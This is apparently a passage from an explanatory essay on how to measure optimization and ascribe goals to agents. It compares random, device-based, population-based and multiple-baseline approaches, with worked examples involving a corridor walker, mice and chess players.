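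The post also considers how a measure should treat the sizes of utilities. It asks for a measure that uses them, doesn't change when we rescale utilities or add a constant, and isn't too sensitive to oddities such as how bad the worst outcome is. Each candidate in the post fails at least one of these tests:

- The tail probability uses only the ranking. The second best of three outcomes gets the same credit whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst.
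- One could instead measure how much of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, the best one accounts for two thirds, or 0.58 bits. If we add an outcome worth minus a million that can never happen, the share drops to almost exactly one third, or 1.58 bits.
- John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to bringing outcomes closer to a certain probability distribution, which suggests counting the bits gained. But the number of bits equals the number of units of utility gained, so doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the optimization.

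MEG does better on all three. It uses the sizes of utilities to predict which mistakes an imperfect agent will make, adjusts β to cancel any change of scale, and ignores outcomes that can't happen. We can extend it to other defaults by finding, among the distributions over outcomes that have the agent's expected utility, the one closest to the default in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and using that divergence as the measure. We still have to choose the default, and the choice affects the result: nine right turns out of ten give 5.3 bits if the default is a fair coin, but 0.5 bits if it is a coin that gives a right turn with probability 0.8.

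*How to measure optimisation power* suggests measuring large deviations from the status quo. It warns that a solution can be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better, so a large number of bits doesn't show that the result matters much. This is less of a problem for ascribing goals, because a chess player who wins narrowly still wanted to win.

### A mechanical explanation as the rival

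A score against a random policy can show that behaviour differs from random behaviour, but many things that aren't random have no goals. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to say the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is at least as short and predicts just as well. Yudkowsky concluded that we should speak of optimization only when there is no better description that leaves it out. This is the case when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict where it will end up, as with a strong chess player facing an unfamiliar opponent.

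*Agents and Devices* turns this condition into a calculation that compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent is a goal and a planner that pursues it and sometimes errs. The method assigns each kind a starting probability of one half, averages the predictions within each kind, and applies Bayes' rule.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg illustrate the difference between devices and agents with three examples taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is best seen as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is literally a device, but describing it as one takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at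 Go" is short.

They tested the method in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacted to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible contexts. An agent wanted one of the four balloons. The verdicts were mostly what a person would say:

| Behaviour | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
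| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 11 to 1 |

The slow route gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and a purely reactive rule predicted the route badly. The last verdict is not very informative about the random walker. A model that chooses each of the four directions with equal probability predicts the walker's steps better than either average does, but the method doesn't allow a third kind of explanation.

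Another trajectory headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. When agents in the model couldn't change goals, the device explanation scored 28 natural units of log-probability higher, or odds of about a trillion to one. When they could, the agent explanation scored 34 units higher. So what we allow agents to do can matter as much as the baseline, and so can the list of goals. For example, a system that followed the walls counted as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals an agent could have.

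Including a device explanation would stop the method from choosing the copying goal by default. For the forty-step agent that goes left on every fifth step, the "go right" explanation took 36.6 bits under this method and the copying goal took 15.4. A device that follows the same pattern also takes about 15.4 bits, if we give it the same allowance for errors and a program of the same length. The device and the copying goal therefore tie, at about 21 bits fewer than "go right", and the method would not favour a wish to follow the pattern over a mere habit of following it. That seems right for a biased shopper, but less so for the postal worker who turns left to empty a letterbox.

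The device explanation also predicts the walker's ten right turns well. If "always turn right" is a 5-bit program and "go right" is a 6-bit goal, the odds stay at 2 to 1 in favour of the device however far the walker goes. Under a fair-coin baseline, the evidence for the same goal grows by one bit with every turn.

The comparison with devices cancels out when we compare two goals with each other. This leaves only how well each goal predicts the actions. The method uses no tail probability, so it avoids the old objection that a tail probability isn't a likelihood. It still depends on how the actions are listed, because it divides an agent's probability equally among the best ones. On the twenty-button machine, "get x" gives each of its nine buttons 1/9, and "avoid z" gives each of its ten buttons 1/10. After ten x's, "avoid z" wins by 4.5 bits, whereas "get x" wins by 4 bits if there is one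 button per outcome. These are the same margins as under the uniform baseline.

The device explanation also needs a prior over devices. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting devices by program length, but one program can contain an interpreter that takes any goal and plans for it. Describing an agent as a device then never takes more extra bits than the length of that interpreter, so evidence for agency stops growing, much as the brute-force player limited the score for winning at chess. They also consider the speed prior, which penalizes long computations. It penalizes planning by devices but not by agents, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice. That would raise the penalty for "go right" from 6 bits to 12, though they offer the factor of two only as an example.

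Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. They suggest that a prior could also reflect how much computation is available to the observer.

### Comparing an agent with its peers

People usually compare one another with a basic level of intelligence rather than with random noise. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that humans give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. They measure only the improbability of what would take them some effort.

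The program baseline also counts the effort of writing a program only once, whereas the uniform baseline credits each of the program's moves separately. If a person can see a simple program that would solve many problems, all the solutions together impress them no more than writing the program would. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which has to search afresh in every game.

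We could make the human habit precise by drawing the comparison policies from a real population, such as other animals of the same species or other networks trained in the same way. This baseline would rest on facts about that population and include only policies that its members could follow. It also wouldn't depend on how we list the actions, because we would be counting members of the population rather than actions.

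With this baseline, the method misses goals that the whole population shares. Suppose we compare a mouse with 1,000 mice, itself included, and it finds food better than half of them do. "Eat" then has a rarity of 1 bit. If it takes 6 bits to describe, it scores −5, below "no preference" with −2. If this mouse also runs clockwise more than any of the others, "run clockwise" has a rarity of 10 bits, and with a length of 7 it scores 3. The method would ascribe to the mouse the goal of running clockwise and not the goal of eating, because it picks out what is unusual about this mouse, even if the cause may be an injury to one ear.

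The baseline could be a population that lacks the goal, such as mice that have just eaten. "Eat" would then score much better. But we would have to suspect that mice want food before we could choose this baseline, and we would need different mice if we suspected a different goal.

Real populations are also small enough to limit which goals we can ascribe. The observed agent belongs to its own population, so among N equally weighted members p is at least 1/N and no rarity exceeds log2(N). A population of all eight billion people alive today would allow about 33 bits. In the invented chess example, the goal of winning took 2,000 bits to describe, so we could not ascribe it even to the world champion. To get past this limit, we would have to fit a model to the population and extrapolate to policies that none of its members follow. With no observations in the tail, the model's shape would determine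 the probabilities there.

A population does help with narrower questions. If two chess players share the goal of winning, comparing them with other players can show that one of them also likes to attack. The length of the shared goal's description need not be counted again, since both candidate goals contain it.

### Dropping the random policy

*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes first measuring an agent's intelligence without reference to its goal, and then comparing equally intelligent agents to see how they differ. An agent counts as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. Measuring intelligence by any fixed goal would be unfair to agents that pursue something else. For example, a machine that makes millions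 of paperclips would be rated as stupid if the measure were how many staples it makes.

Two machines that harness energy equally well, but use it to make paperclips in one case and staples in the other, would then differ in something that resembles a goal. According to the essay, some agents may not have a goal. A mouse's brain, for example, may contain no utility function, only learned estimates of how good various situations are. Changing one of these estimates might just make the mouse behave wastefully, because the estimate for a situation has to be consistent with the estimates for the situations it leads to.

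This approach doesn't need a baseline over policies, but it does need a distribution over goals to define "useful for almost any purpose". The essay acknowledges this difficulty with the example of agents that understand quantum mechanics and have randomly drawn goals. An observer who knows only Newtonian physics might see such an agent building very particular arrangements of matter and conclude that it has an oddly specific taste, when it is building quantum computers. The essay then cites Bertrand's paradox to show that a maximum-entropy distribution generally depends on how we describe the possibilities. The approach is also of little use for agents like the walker, whose ten right turns gather no resources.

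In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether the reward in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence has to be an arbitrary choice. McCane proposes intervention complexity, a reward that comes from the environment and requires no outside judgement of what is good. It depends on a resource function, which may count program length, running time or energy. McCane lists five properties of the reward, including universality and a preference for achieving things.

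But each resource function has its own canonical reward, and McCane describes this function as encoding an inductive bias. The choice of function can matter in the corridor. Every walk of ten turns uses the same amount of resources if we count actions, but if we count program length, "always right" takes 5 bits and a patternless walk takes 14. McCane also proves that the measure can be computed in a manageable amount of time if we count actions, but is in general uncomputable if we count program length. This is a practical reason to count actions, though a measure that is easy to compute may not be the one that identifies goals correctly.

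### Goals that win under every baseline

If we cannot justify one baseline over all others, we can choose a class of reasonable baselines and ascribe a goal only if it ranks first under all of them. Observers who accept the class would then ascribe the same goals, even if they disagree about which baseline is right.

Take the walker with ten right turns, and suppose that any coin with a chance of landing right between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable.

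| Chance that the coin lands right | "Go right" | "Same choice every time" | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 3.3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 | −2 |

No goal does best under every coin in the class, so under the strict rule we ascribe none. We can still rule out "no preference", which trails both of the others by more than 3 bits under every coin. It is more useful to report the goals that no other candidate beats under every coin, which here are "go right" and "same choice every time".

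Watching for longer doesn't decide between these two. After a hundred right turns, "go right" leads by about 56 bits if the coin lands right with probability 0.4, but trails by 2 bits if the probability is 0.6. The difference made by the choice of baseline grows with the number of turns observed. By contrast, the smallest lead of "go right" over "no preference" has risen from about 3 bits to about 70.

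The result depends on which baselines the class admits. The most cautious class admits every baseline that gives the observed policy some probability, and it is too broad to be useful. One of its baselines always draws the observed policy, so p is 1 for every goal and the shortest goal wins. Another might put nearly all its probability on a policy that matches the observed policy on one goal but not on its rival, so p is close to 1 for the first goal, which then scores badly. A goal can therefore beat a rival under every baseline in the class only if it is shorter and every policy that matches the observed policy on that goal also matches it on the rival. If "no preference" has the shortest description, no goal can beat it under every baseline.

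A class that includes the program baseline has a milder version of this problem. If "always right" is a 5-bit program, the rarity of "go right" is at most 5 bits under that baseline, and its lead over "no preference" is at most 1 bit. Even a million right turns can't raise the guaranteed lead above 1 bit, however unlikely they are under a fair coin. If the class also includes the fair coin, the copying goal will often win under the coin and lose under the program baseline, which leaves several goals that no other goal beats under every baseline in the class.

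We could average the baselines instead of requiring them to agree. Mixing the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 coins in equal parts gives "go right" a score of −2.9, "same choice every time" −1.3 and "no preference" −2, although each of the three goals scores highest under one of the coins. Averaging always produces a ranking, but we have to choose the weights. It also favours whichever baseline makes a goal look easiest. If a baseline has a weight of one third, p under the mixture is at least a third of p under that baseline, so the goal's rarity is at most 1.6 bits higher than under that baseline.

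A list of several possible goals can be enough to act on. Another right turn at the next fork fits both "go right" and "same choice every time", so someone who wanted to help the walker could open the door on the right without knowing which goal is correct. If that door were locked before the walk began, the help needed would depend on the goal. The walker would need the key if the goal were to go right, but would be content to go left at every fork if it were only to make the same choice every time.
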